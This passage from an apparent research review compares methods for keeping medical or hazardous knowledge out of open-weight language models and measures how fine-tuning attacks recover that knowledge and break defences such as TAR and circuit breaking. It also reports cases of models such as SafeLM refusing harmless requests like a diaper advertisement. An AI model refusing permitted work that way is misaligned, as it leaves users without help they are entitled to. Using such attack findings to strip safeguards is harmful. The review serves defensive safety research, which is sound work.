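| 224M | 1.26 → 1.32 | 2.54 → 2.29 | 3.79 → 1.43 | 4.27 → 2.71 |
| 521M | 1.37 → 1.54 | 2.64 → 2.34 | 5.35 → 1.63 | 5.33 → 2.32 |

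The filtered models reached parity on PubMed without getting any better at medical questions, and their loss on the answers even rose slightly. Before the attack, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed articles was only 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's. Two or three steps of fine-tuning might close such a small gap mostly by teaching the model how journal articles are written. The unfiltered model did not get this benefit because it was not fine-tuned before the comparison. Parity therefore does not mean that an attacker has restored the missing medical knowledge, and the small number of tokens the filtered models needed to reach it probably understates how much fine-tuning that would take.

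At parity, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions, even though they had trained on more medical text. At 521 million parameters, the difference in loss was 0.78, which means each token of a correct answer was on average a little less than half as likely under the suppressed model as under the filtered one. This advantage in loss was 1.45 for the smallest model, so it shrank with size while the ratio of tokens grew. RMU lost almost all of its advantage by parity.

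The suppressed and token-filtered models with 521 million parameters ended with similar losses, 2.32 and 2.34. The suppressed model had by then trained on 1.58 million tokens of PubMed text and the filtered model on 0.18 million, which counts in favour of suppression. But an attacker who can collect 0.18 million tokens can probably collect 1.58 million, so it would also be useful to compare the models after both receive the longer attack.

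Glarou and Jaggi ran such an attack on their two largest models, continuing to 8 million tokens for the 521-million-parameter model and 16 million for the 1,030-million-parameter model. The suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered models at both PubMed articles and medical questions throughout the attack, and the gap on the questions was larger at the bigger size. But by the end, the suppressed models were no longer worse than the token-filtered models at medical questions at either size. The case for suppression over token filtering is therefore weaker than the parity results suggest if the main concern is what a determined attacker can eventually get from the model.

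The lead over token filtering disappeared earlier in the larger model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that hiding medical tokens may matter more as models grow, and propose combining it with suppression. A simpler explanation is that they used different settings for the largest model. They raised the share of hidden tokens from 15% to 20% and weakened suppression, and both changes favour token filtering. These longer attacks also used only one ordering of the data.

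Fine-tuning on PubMed also damaged the models' other abilities. At parity, the 521-million-parameter suppressed model's loss on general exam questions was 0.71 higher than the unfiltered model's, up from 0.28 higher before the attack. The filtered model's loss at parity was 0.15 higher. Part of the protection may therefore come from leaving attackers with a less useful model. Attackers could try to avoid this damage, but DETER did not test an attack designed to avoid it.

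### Longer attacks and other kinds of attack

A defence that holds for a fixed number of fine-tuning steps may fail soon afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this on six defences meant to keep models refusing harmful requests. They applied each defence to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

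In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. A defence called VAA kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model had started with much lower general ability than its undefended version. In some other runs, fine-tuning made the model more willing to give harmful answers but reduced its general ability.

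Zloczower and colleagues argue that such defences protect a model only near its released weights, or against a short simulated attack, and that nothing maintains the protection once training moves the weights further away. Suppression during pretraining doesn't simulate an attacker, so this explanation may not apply to it. Researchers should still show resistance as a curve over the whole attack, alongside general ability and results for an undefended model under the same attack. The longer DETER attacks partly meet this standard, but they are still short compared with the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

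Several other limits affect the DETER results:

- **Pretraining runs:** The researchers pretrained each model once. The three fine-tuning runs differ only in the order of the PubMed text, so they give no idea of how much resistance would vary between two models pretrained in the same way. This matters most for the sudden rise between 224 and 521 million parameters.
- **Settings at the largest size:** Both suppression and token filtering used different settings at 1,030 million parameters, so the last step of the trend mixes the effect of size with the effect of those changes.
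- **Kinds of attack:** Every attack fine-tuned the model on the same collection of journal articles. An attacker might get further with textbooks or worked exam questions, or with a method that changes only a small part of the model. The last of these was the kind of fine-tuning that largely broke TAR.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, offer a template for a fuller test. They measure a model every 100 steps during an attack and multiply its safety by its capability:

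TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. A model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.5 would score 0.375. Adding up the scores over the whole attack gives the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Here T is the length of the attack. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack. Because the multiplication happens at each point in time, a model cannot get a high score by being safe but useless early in the attack and capable but dangerous later.

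The study fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on each of four kinds of data: biology papers, artificial conversations about biology, hazardous biology text, and harmless text that switched to harmful text partway through. TAR came last with a TRI of 0.145. It appeared safe throughout, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing would give a safety of 0.75 on four-option questions, while TAR averaged 0.917. A model that simply lacked the knowledge would not do so much worse than guessing, so TAR had probably stopped answering properly.

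The integral has its own weakness, since general ability raises the score. The top score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. The integral is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same model, such as one with suppression and one without.

Researchers would also have to measure DETER's models at much shorter intervals. A hundred steps in *TamperTest* cover up to 1.6 million tokens. By then, all of the filtered models and three of the four suppressed ones would have reached parity, if they learned at the same rate as in DETER. Loss on correct answers would be a better measure than accuracy at these model sizes. With these changes, researchers could run several kinds of attack on several pretrained copies of each model and report the most successful attack along with the average.

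The experience with TAR suggests another test, which needs no medical text. Researchers could fine-tune a suppressed model on ordinary web pages and see whether its medical loss falls back to that of the filtered model. A quick fall would mean that suppression had mostly hidden what the model knew. DETER's training already includes a mild version of this test, because up to 50 ordinary steps follow the last suppression step. After those steps, the largest model's PubMed loss was still 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, but the learning rate is at its lowest by that stage, so the steps could undo little of the suppression.

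## Measuring the damage to what the model should keep

Suppression is only useful if the model stays good at everything except medicine, including biology, the closest field.

### Why harmless knowledge is at risk

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why hazardous and harmless science are hard to separate inside a language model. First, they use the same words. Vaccine research and an attempt to make a virus spread more easily both involve mutations, receptors and cell cultures. Second, the early and middle layers turn those words into general concepts that both kinds of text need, and the processing diverges mostly in later layers. Third, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions (known as superposition), so even unrelated concepts share directions in its internal representations.

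Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this sharing with a quantity they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction that represents concept i, scaled to length 1, then its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

An entanglement of 0 means that a change along that direction doesn't affect the other concepts, while 1 means that another concept lies along exactly the same line. When N concepts share M dimensions and N is greater than M, the largest entanglement must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). The researchers' toy network had 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, so its largest entanglement had to be at least 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

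This could be a problem for DETER, because filtering makes medicine rare in the training data. If medical concepts then overlap more with other concepts, suppressing them should damage those other concepts more. The effect can't be very strong, since suppression had a better trade-off with general loss when the researchers filtered the data first.

Two studies of finished models show how much damage the overlap can cause. Ronchetti tried to avoid this damage by blocking any weight change along the directions that harmless technical questions use most. In one version, the accuracy of Granite-4.2-3B on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But its accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. General accuracy dropped in every configuration where accuracy on the hazardous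 questions dropped a lot.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) paired harmful and harmless uses of 68 concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned models on both, then used unlearning to remove only the harmful uses. Gradient ascent made the models worse at the harmless questions than they had been before any fine-tuning, even though the method also included ordinary training on the harmless answers. They also scored each model by subtracting its harmfulness on harmful questions from its helpfulness on harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best unlearning method, RMU, scored 0.31, while a model fine-tuned only on the harmless answers scored 0.62. They did not tune each method's settings, so gradient ascent might do somewhat better with tuning.

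### Three distances from medicine

Glarou and Jaggi check for damage in the field nearest to medicine, in other academic subjects and in general text.

| Distance from medicine | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest field | 454 high school and college biology questions | Biology task loss |
| Other knowledge | 11,817 questions in 46 other subjects | General task loss |
| General text | Held-out web documents that pass the medical filter | General loss |

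They score these questions the same way as the medical ones, by the loss on the correct answer. This loss varies between checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so they average it over four from the last 10% of training.

Small models get so many exam questions wrong that accuracy would miss much of the damage. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% and a wrong answer a higher one. If suppression lowers that 5% to 1%, accuracy doesn't change because the model was already wrong, but the loss on that question rises by log 5, or about 1.6. In early experiments for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for multiple-choice scores to show whether filtering had any effect.

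Loss has a disadvantage too, because it doesn't directly measure how well a model does what people use it for. If loss on biology questions rises by 0.5, each token of a correct answer is about 40% less likely on average, but a biology teacher can't tell from that how many more mistakes the model will make.

### What suppression cost

The table shows how much each loss rose above the unfiltered model's at 1,030 million parameters, before any fine-tuning attack.

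| Method | General loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Suppression hardly affected the model's predictions on general text. Each token of a correct answer became about 60 times less likely in medicine, about 45% less likely in biology, and about 15% less likely in the other subjects.

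In the largest model, most of the harm to biology came from filtering, which alone raised biology loss by 0.44. Suppression added another 0.15. In the smaller models, suppression added 0.52 at 113 million parameters, 0.43 at 224 million and 0.30 at 521 million. The added loss shrank as model size increased, although the last drop also reflects the weaker suppression that Glarou and Jaggi used on their largest model.

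Small differences between these numbers don't mean much, because each model comes from one pretraining run and the results also depend on the choice of checkpoint. For the suppressed model with 521 million parameters, biology loss is 0.70 above the unfiltered model's when averaged over four checkpoints and 0.80 above it at the final checkpoint. At 224 million parameters, the filtered and suppressed models both did slightly better than the unfiltered model in the general subjects, which is probably noise. But the suppressed models had a higher general task loss than the filtered models at all four sizes, by 0.05 to 0.16, so suppression probably does raise that loss slightly.

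### The selectivity ratio

One way to summarise these results is to divide the harm to medicine by the harm to biology:

selectivity = rise in medical task loss / rise in biology task loss

For suppression in the largest model, this is 4.09 / 0.59, or about 6.9. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
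| 224M | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 521M | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 1,030M | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Suppression is the most selective method at every model size, though its lead over RMU in the smallest model is too small to be meaningful. It is also the only method whose ratio rises with each increase in model size.

A high ratio doesn't imply much resistance to fine-tuning. RMU is more selective than filtering at every size, but an attacker needs only about 40% more text to overcome it. The ratio uses medical loss before the attack, so a method can score well merely by making the model's medical answers worse.

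The result also depends on the kind of text. In the smallest suppressed model, the loss rose slightly more on biology abstracts than on medical articles, so a ratio based on those texts would be about 0.9 instead of 3.9. In the two largest models, suppression separated medicine from biology better than the other methods on both articles and exam questions. The evidence for selective suppression therefore comes mainly from those two models.

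### Which comparisons are fair

Glarou and Jaggi tried to compare methods at similar general loss. In each of the three smaller models, suppression, RMU and token filtering raised general loss by amounts within 0.01 of each other. In the largest model, suppression raised it by 0.01, and each of the other two methods raised it by 0.06.

At 521 million parameters, suppression and token filtering raised biology loss by about the same amount (0.70 and 0.72), but suppression raised medicine loss far more (4.79 compared with 2.61). In the two smaller models, suppression damaged biology more than token filtering did. It did clearly less damage only in the largest model, where biology loss rose by 0.59 compared with 1.01 for token filtering. Some of that gap is surely due to the weaker suppression and stricter token filtering at that size.

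The comparison with RMU at 521 million parameters is better matched. Both methods used the same number of medical tokens and had similar general task loss, but RMU raised biology loss by 1.01. The researchers had picked the RMU settings that gave the most resistance to fine-tuning, so weaker settings might have done less damage to biology knowledge.

Filtering alone does less damage than the other methods to everything, including medicine, so the comparison isn't matched. It would be fairer to widen the document filter until it harmed biology as much as suppression does, then compare how well the two models resist an attack. DETER doesn't include that test.

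General loss, which had already failed to reveal the severe damage to biology from shared optimizer states, also leaves out some of the text that the model should keep. The researchers measure it on documents that pass the filter, and they measure medical loss on documents that score high enough for the forget set. Neither measure covers the documents between the two thresholds, which make up about 15% of the corpus and include most of the harmless text that the filter wrongly removes. The exam results have a similar gap, because the researchers left out questions on nutrition, human ageing and human sexuality.

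Glarou and Jaggi split the biology preprints into 18 ordinary biology subjects and eight close to medicine, including microbiology, immunology and neuroscience. At every model size, suppression did more harm on the subjects close to medicine than on any other biology test. A microbiologist would therefore notice more damage than the figures for biology exams suggest.

### Side effects that nobody has measured

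All the DETER results come from models that had only been pretrained. Developers normally train such models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but nobody has done this with a suppressed model.

Pretraining on filtered text seems to do little damage to unrelated abilities. After instruction training, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in science or other subjects outside biology and medicine. They also answered ordinary requests about as well as models trained on unfiltered text. *Deep Ignorance* likewise found no loss of unrelated abilities in its filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. None of these models was trained with gradient ascent, so the results don't show whether suppression adds damage.

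Nobody has tested suppressed models on multi-step reasoning either. DETER's exam measure could miss damage to this ability because it is based only on the probability of a short answer.

Suppression may also make it harder to fine-tune a model on medicine for legitimate purposes. A hospital adapting an open-weight model to its own records would do much the same thing as the attacker in DETER. In that attack, the suppressed model with 521 million parameters needed more medical text than the filtered one and ended up worse in both biology and general subjects. At parity, its biology loss was 1.18 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.66 for the filtered model. The attacker chose a learning rate for speed. A hospital could use a lower one and mix in ordinary text, which might prevent much of the damage, but no one has tried it.

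A doctor could instead paste the relevant guideline into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use information supplied this way, which helps both honest users and attackers. Suppressed models might be worse at using it, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of medical words the model would need to repeat. In the experiments with toxic text, Wang and colleagues found that an unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting even harmless posts from the same source.

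### What the model does when someone asks

People will still ask medical questions of a model whose medical knowledge has been suppressed. The filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating "bacteria". Other answers were fluent but false, such as one that said dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. An answer like that could hurt a patient who believes it, so a refusal would be much better.

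Gradient ascent probably won't produce refusals by itself. Ronchetti applied a form of it to several finished models without using any examples of refusals. Qwen3.5-4B, which already refused most hazardous requests, began refusing nearly all of them. SmolLM3-3B had complied with almost 99% of such requests and still did afterward. A model straight out of pretraining has had no refusal training either, so the developer would have to add it.

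Rathi and Radford tested how well filtered models learn to refuse. They fine-tuned their chat models on common health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests paired with normal answers, then tested them on new examples of both. Models pretrained with token removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

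Other safety work during pretraining may also lead to excessive refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model with safety measures built into its pretraining, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. SafeLM also refused to help with an advertisement for diapers. These are only two examples, but they are a reason to test suppressed models on harmless requests.

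The order of later training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared teaching models to refuse when they don't know an answer with teaching them to refuse when a request is unsafe. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability, while teaching them second preserved it. A suppressed model would need both kinds, since it lacks medical knowledge and a developer wouldn't want it to guess.

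### Why toxicity research found the opposite

Experiments with toxic text suggest that a model may be easier to control if it has seen the unwanted material. Li and colleagues pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then used several techniques to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

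| Technique | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Asking for respectful answers | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Training on ordinary instructions | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Steering shifts the model's internal representations away from toxicity as it generates text. The model trained on some toxic text started out more toxic than the one trained on clean text, but became less toxic than it under every technique, sometimes by a wide margin. A model trained with more 4chan text also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which gave steering a better target. The benefit of steering began to shrink when toxic text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

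Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict their own results. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can learn the easy rule of refusing whenever the text looks unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognise because most of its words also appear in ordinary writing. The model has to understand how people are using those words, which it learns from examples.

They found some support for this explanation by training simple classifiers on the models' internal representations. The filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model could, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that barely appeared in their training data.

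Suppression partly resembles both cases. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and DETER filters out most medical documents, so medical text should be unfamiliar to a suppressed model. But the suppression steps also regularly expose the model to such text. To make medical words less likely while still predicting ordinary ones, the network needs some internal signal that a text is medical, which refusal training could also use.

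One reason for doubt is that DETER filters whole documents, and the document-filtered model was the one that refused too much. Another is that Wang and colleagues found that training against toxic tokens improved recognition of toxicity, but their models were also learning to predict the harmless words around those tokens, and DETER's suppression steps don't include that training. My best guess is that suppressed models can learn to refuse medical questions as a group, with some risk that the refusals spread into biology. Repeating Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment on the DETER models would settle this with fairly little effort.

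### People who need the knowledge

Nobody wants to keep medicine out of language models, but the hazardous knowledge that unlearning is meant to keep out also has legitimate users. The hazardous biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* include a category on viral vectors, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies and vaccines. Someone defending a computer network has to understand how attacks work to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them.

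Some biologists already work with models that lack this kind of knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, livestock and crops. ESM3-open, a protein model, had many viral proteins removed from its training data. Both decisions affect people working on antiviral drugs or plant diseases. Nobody knows how much better Evo 2 would be at this work without the filter, so we can't weigh the harm to these researchers against the gain in safety.

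The conflict is worse for a narrow target than it was for medicine in DETER. Biology is a separate field from medicine with plenty of its own text, so ordinary training can repair some of the damage to it. A developer worried about pandemics would want to keep vaccine design and remove methods for making viruses more dangerous, but both belong to virology. If suppressed models are as poor at telling medical specialties apart as filtered models are, it will be hard to train them later to help with vaccine design and refuse requests for the dangerous methods.

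For models that companies host themselves, Rathi and Radford suggest a compromise in which the public gets the filtered version and vetted users get one with the full knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model could do something similar by releasing the suppressed weights and hosting a complete model for approved researchers. This would help a university laboratory with time to apply for access, but it would help less for a small clinic that chose an open-weight model to keep patient records on site.

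## Choosing between suppression and other ways to keep knowledge out

Suppression is one of several ways to keep knowledge out of an open-weight model. Researchers have tested some of the others on larger models than DETER's, or on subjects closer to real hazards. The methods differ mainly in how much text developers have to label, how early they must know what to remove, and how much harm a wrong label does.

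### Filtering whole documents

Document filtering is the simplest of these methods and has been tested against the longest fine-tuning attack. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, because a classifier read only the documents flagged by a keyword search.

The researchers attacked these filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks changed all the weights, and the other two used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences in the same comparison. One of these defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to turn its internal representations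 of hazardous text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

The 305-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* was nearly 150 times as long as the 2.09 million tokens that brought DETER's largest suppressed model to parity. This difference doesn't show that filtering is stronger than suppression, because the two numbers measure different things. *Deep Ignorance* fixed the attack's length and tracked how well the model answered questions about hazardous biology. DETER's figure is the number of tokens needed to reach parity on medical articles. Its three smaller filtered models reached that parity without getting better at medical questions, so they would have looked more resistant if judged by questions.

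The subjects and the models differ too. Medicine is far more common on the web than weapons-related biology, so a model filtered for medicine probably keeps more of the surrounding vocabulary. The attacks are also closer in length when measured as a share of pretraining. The 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of the pretraining text, while DETER's longest attack on its largest model, at 16 million tokens, is about 0.08%. The fairest comparison is within DETER, which tested filtering alone and filtering plus suppression against the same attack.

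*Deep Ignorance* also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite hazardous papers with either subtle errors or constant references to school-level cell biology, then mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The paper suggests that the documents may have taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better. Gradient ascent gives the models no substitute text to learn from, which may be one of its advantages.

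Filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the amount of harmful information in a released model isn't enough to determine how fast an attacker will restore a capability. In one constructed case, a model with no such information recovers the capability in a single gradient step.

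Two networks can give the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Suppose a network stores a weight w as kv, where k is fixed and training adjusts v. The gradient with respect to v is k times the gradient with respect to w, so a step of size η on v changes w by k²η times the gradient with respect to w. For the same w, the network gives the same outputs with k = 10 as with k = 1, but each step moves w 100 times as far. An attacker could get the same effect by raising the learning rate. In a real network, however, some directions can be easy to learn and others hard, and a single learning rate can't undo that difference.

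Rosati and colleagues also found that the order of training can change recovery time even when the information content stays the same. Suppression could therefore add resistance even if filtering had already removed all the relevant text, though nobody has shown that suppression works this way in DETER.

Filtering alone suits a developer who wants a well-tested method that takes little compute and leaves the training loop unchanged. It also did the least damage to the model's knowledge of biology in DETER, so it is the better choice if preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects matters more than extra resistance.

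### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous knowledge can also appear in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Token filtering can remove such phrases and keep the rest of the page, whereas a document filter has to keep or remove the whole page.

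Rathi and Radford tested both loss masking, which leaves medical words in the text as context, and token removal, which replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never receives them as input. To label the medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal representations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found about 600 medical features in the model Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels with less compute, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

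The effect of filtering can be measured as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as the filtered one. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown grew with model size for both token removal and document filtering. For the largest model, it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

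The 7,000-fold slowdown describes the model before an attack. It doesn't mean an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute, because fine-tuning on medical text is a far more efficient way to learn medicine than pretraining on general text. Overcoming token removal took 13 times as much medical text as overcoming RMU, and overcoming loss masking took only 3 times as much.

In one study, token filtering could reduce a 521-million-parameter model's medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to its knowledge of biology. On DETER's exam questions, the two kinds of filtering had nearly the same selectivity ratio, so token filtering had almost no such advantage. The two studies used different classifiers and thresholds, so the advantage may depend on how well the filter is tuned.

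Even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold and removing more text. This worked better in larger models, which could learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text, but it also reduced performance overall.

Poor training labels affected token classifiers less than document classifiers. In one test, a 13-million-parameter model labeled the training data for classifiers based on a 224-million-parameter model. The token classifier became more accurate than the small model that labeled its data, while the document classifier became less accurate. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were also nearly as good as those trained on token labels. This would help with a rare hazard, where experts might be able to label some documents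 but not every word.

Token filtering is a good choice when hazardous passages are scattered through useful text, or when the developer plans to teach the model to refuse questions on the subject.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing lets the model learn from hazardous text but directs most of that learning into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) credits Cloud and colleagues with introducing the method in 2024. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

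| Label on the text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Removable weights only |
| Harmless | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
| None | All | All |

Training on harmless text without using the removable weights prepares the model to work after they are deleted. SGTM differs from filtering in what happens to unlabelled text. Once the removable weights specialise in a subject, they contribute most to predictions about it, so they receive the largest updates from unlabelled documents on that subject. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the updates directly.

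One test with English and Spanish stories left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the weights meant to hold Spanish were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leak was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all of that text. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are tiny models.

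In the Wikipedia experiment, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer were reserved for biology. The model was then fine-tuned on equal amounts of biology and other text.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to restore biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow document filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict document filter | 350 | 92 million |
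| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, but no more than the strict filter. It kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than that filter did, but its general loss was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from being a slightly worse model. In the later part of the fine-tuning attack, it behaved like a narrowly filtered model with equally poor general performance.

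These token counts are another reason not to compare studies directly. Here, the model with the narrow filter matched an unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of attack, while a filtered DETER model of similar size matched its unfiltered counterpart after 0.12 million. A likely reason is that the unfiltered Wikipedia model was harder to match than DETER's, because it had trained on the same kind of articles as the test used. DETER's unfiltered model had trained on web pages and was tested on journal articles.

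*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that puts the removable knowledge into separate modules. GRAM adds several small networks to each layer, one for each restricted subject. A batch of virology text runs through both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main network, which lets the developer trade cleaner removal against better learning. Ordinary batches sometimes run with a random module switched on, so the main network learns to work with or without it.

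One study trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text, which is closer to how rare real hazardous text is than the 9% that medicine made up in DETER. When every document was labelled, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering.

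When the researchers removed half of the labels, GRAM did much better than filtering. They scored each model by the fraction of the ordinary model's training needed to match its loss on a restricted subject, so 1 means no removal and lower is better. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. In other experiments with full labels, GRAM stayed close to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens at every size, so it is weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could do.

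The developer also gets a complete model from the same training run. Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects, and Roland and colleagues produced the five they tested with about a fifth of the compute that training separate filtered models would need. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and host the full version for approved researchers. The developer would have to keep the full weights secure, since anyone who stole them would also get the virology module.

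A simpler way to get two models is to pretrain on filtered text, publish that model, and privately continue training a copy on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons trained this way matched GRAM when all the text had labels, but the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active. GRAM is therefore most useful when labels are incomplete or the developer needs many combinations. Nobody has tested GRAM with later instruction training, and building it into a large training system would take considerable engineering.

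### Distilling an unlearned model

If a developer discovers a danger only after pretraining, distillation can address it without a filtered corpus. A new network trained to copy an unlearned model does not acquire most of the knowledge still hidden in that model.

The drawback is the compute needed to train a new network. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model with random noise instead of starting afresh, then repairs it by distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. The paper measures the result on a scale from unlearning alone to data filtering:

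robustness gained = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the unwanted subject after a fine-tuning attack. A value of 0 means distillation added nothing, and 1 means the model was as robust as one trained on filtered data. Reaching 0.5 took roughly 30% of the compute of training from scratch. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger open-weight model, the researchers struggled to restore general performance after adding the noise.

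Fabien Roger objected that copying an unlearned model amounts to filtering. The team answered that unlearning needs labels for very little text, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in their language experiment. Roger replied that a developer could train a classifier on the same small sample and use it to label all the pretraining data, which is how DETER and most filtering studies get their labels.

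A team member raised a better distinction, based on what a teacher model can leak to a student during distillation. Suppose the developer wants to hide the fact that a company has a data centre in one city, and a harmless sentence mentions the company's data centre in another city. A teacher trained on both facts will give some probability to the secret city when predicting that sentence, and the student can learn the secret from those probabilities. Filtering out sentences about the secret city wouldn't prevent this, but unlearning the fact in the teacher could. The problem arises only in distillation. A model pretrained on filtered text has no teacher, so Roger's comparison still seems right for a developer who hasn't started pretraining.

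Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one. The extra work is then mainly the unlearning, and the developer can check that it worked before starting the longer distillation run.

### Defences added to a finished model

Post-training defences are cheaper still, and some of them try to make the next round of fine-tuning fail. TAR, the best-known early attempt, repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack on weights θ, TAR lowers a combined loss of roughly this form:

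loss = (success of the attacked model A(θ)) + λ × (damage to the original model θ)

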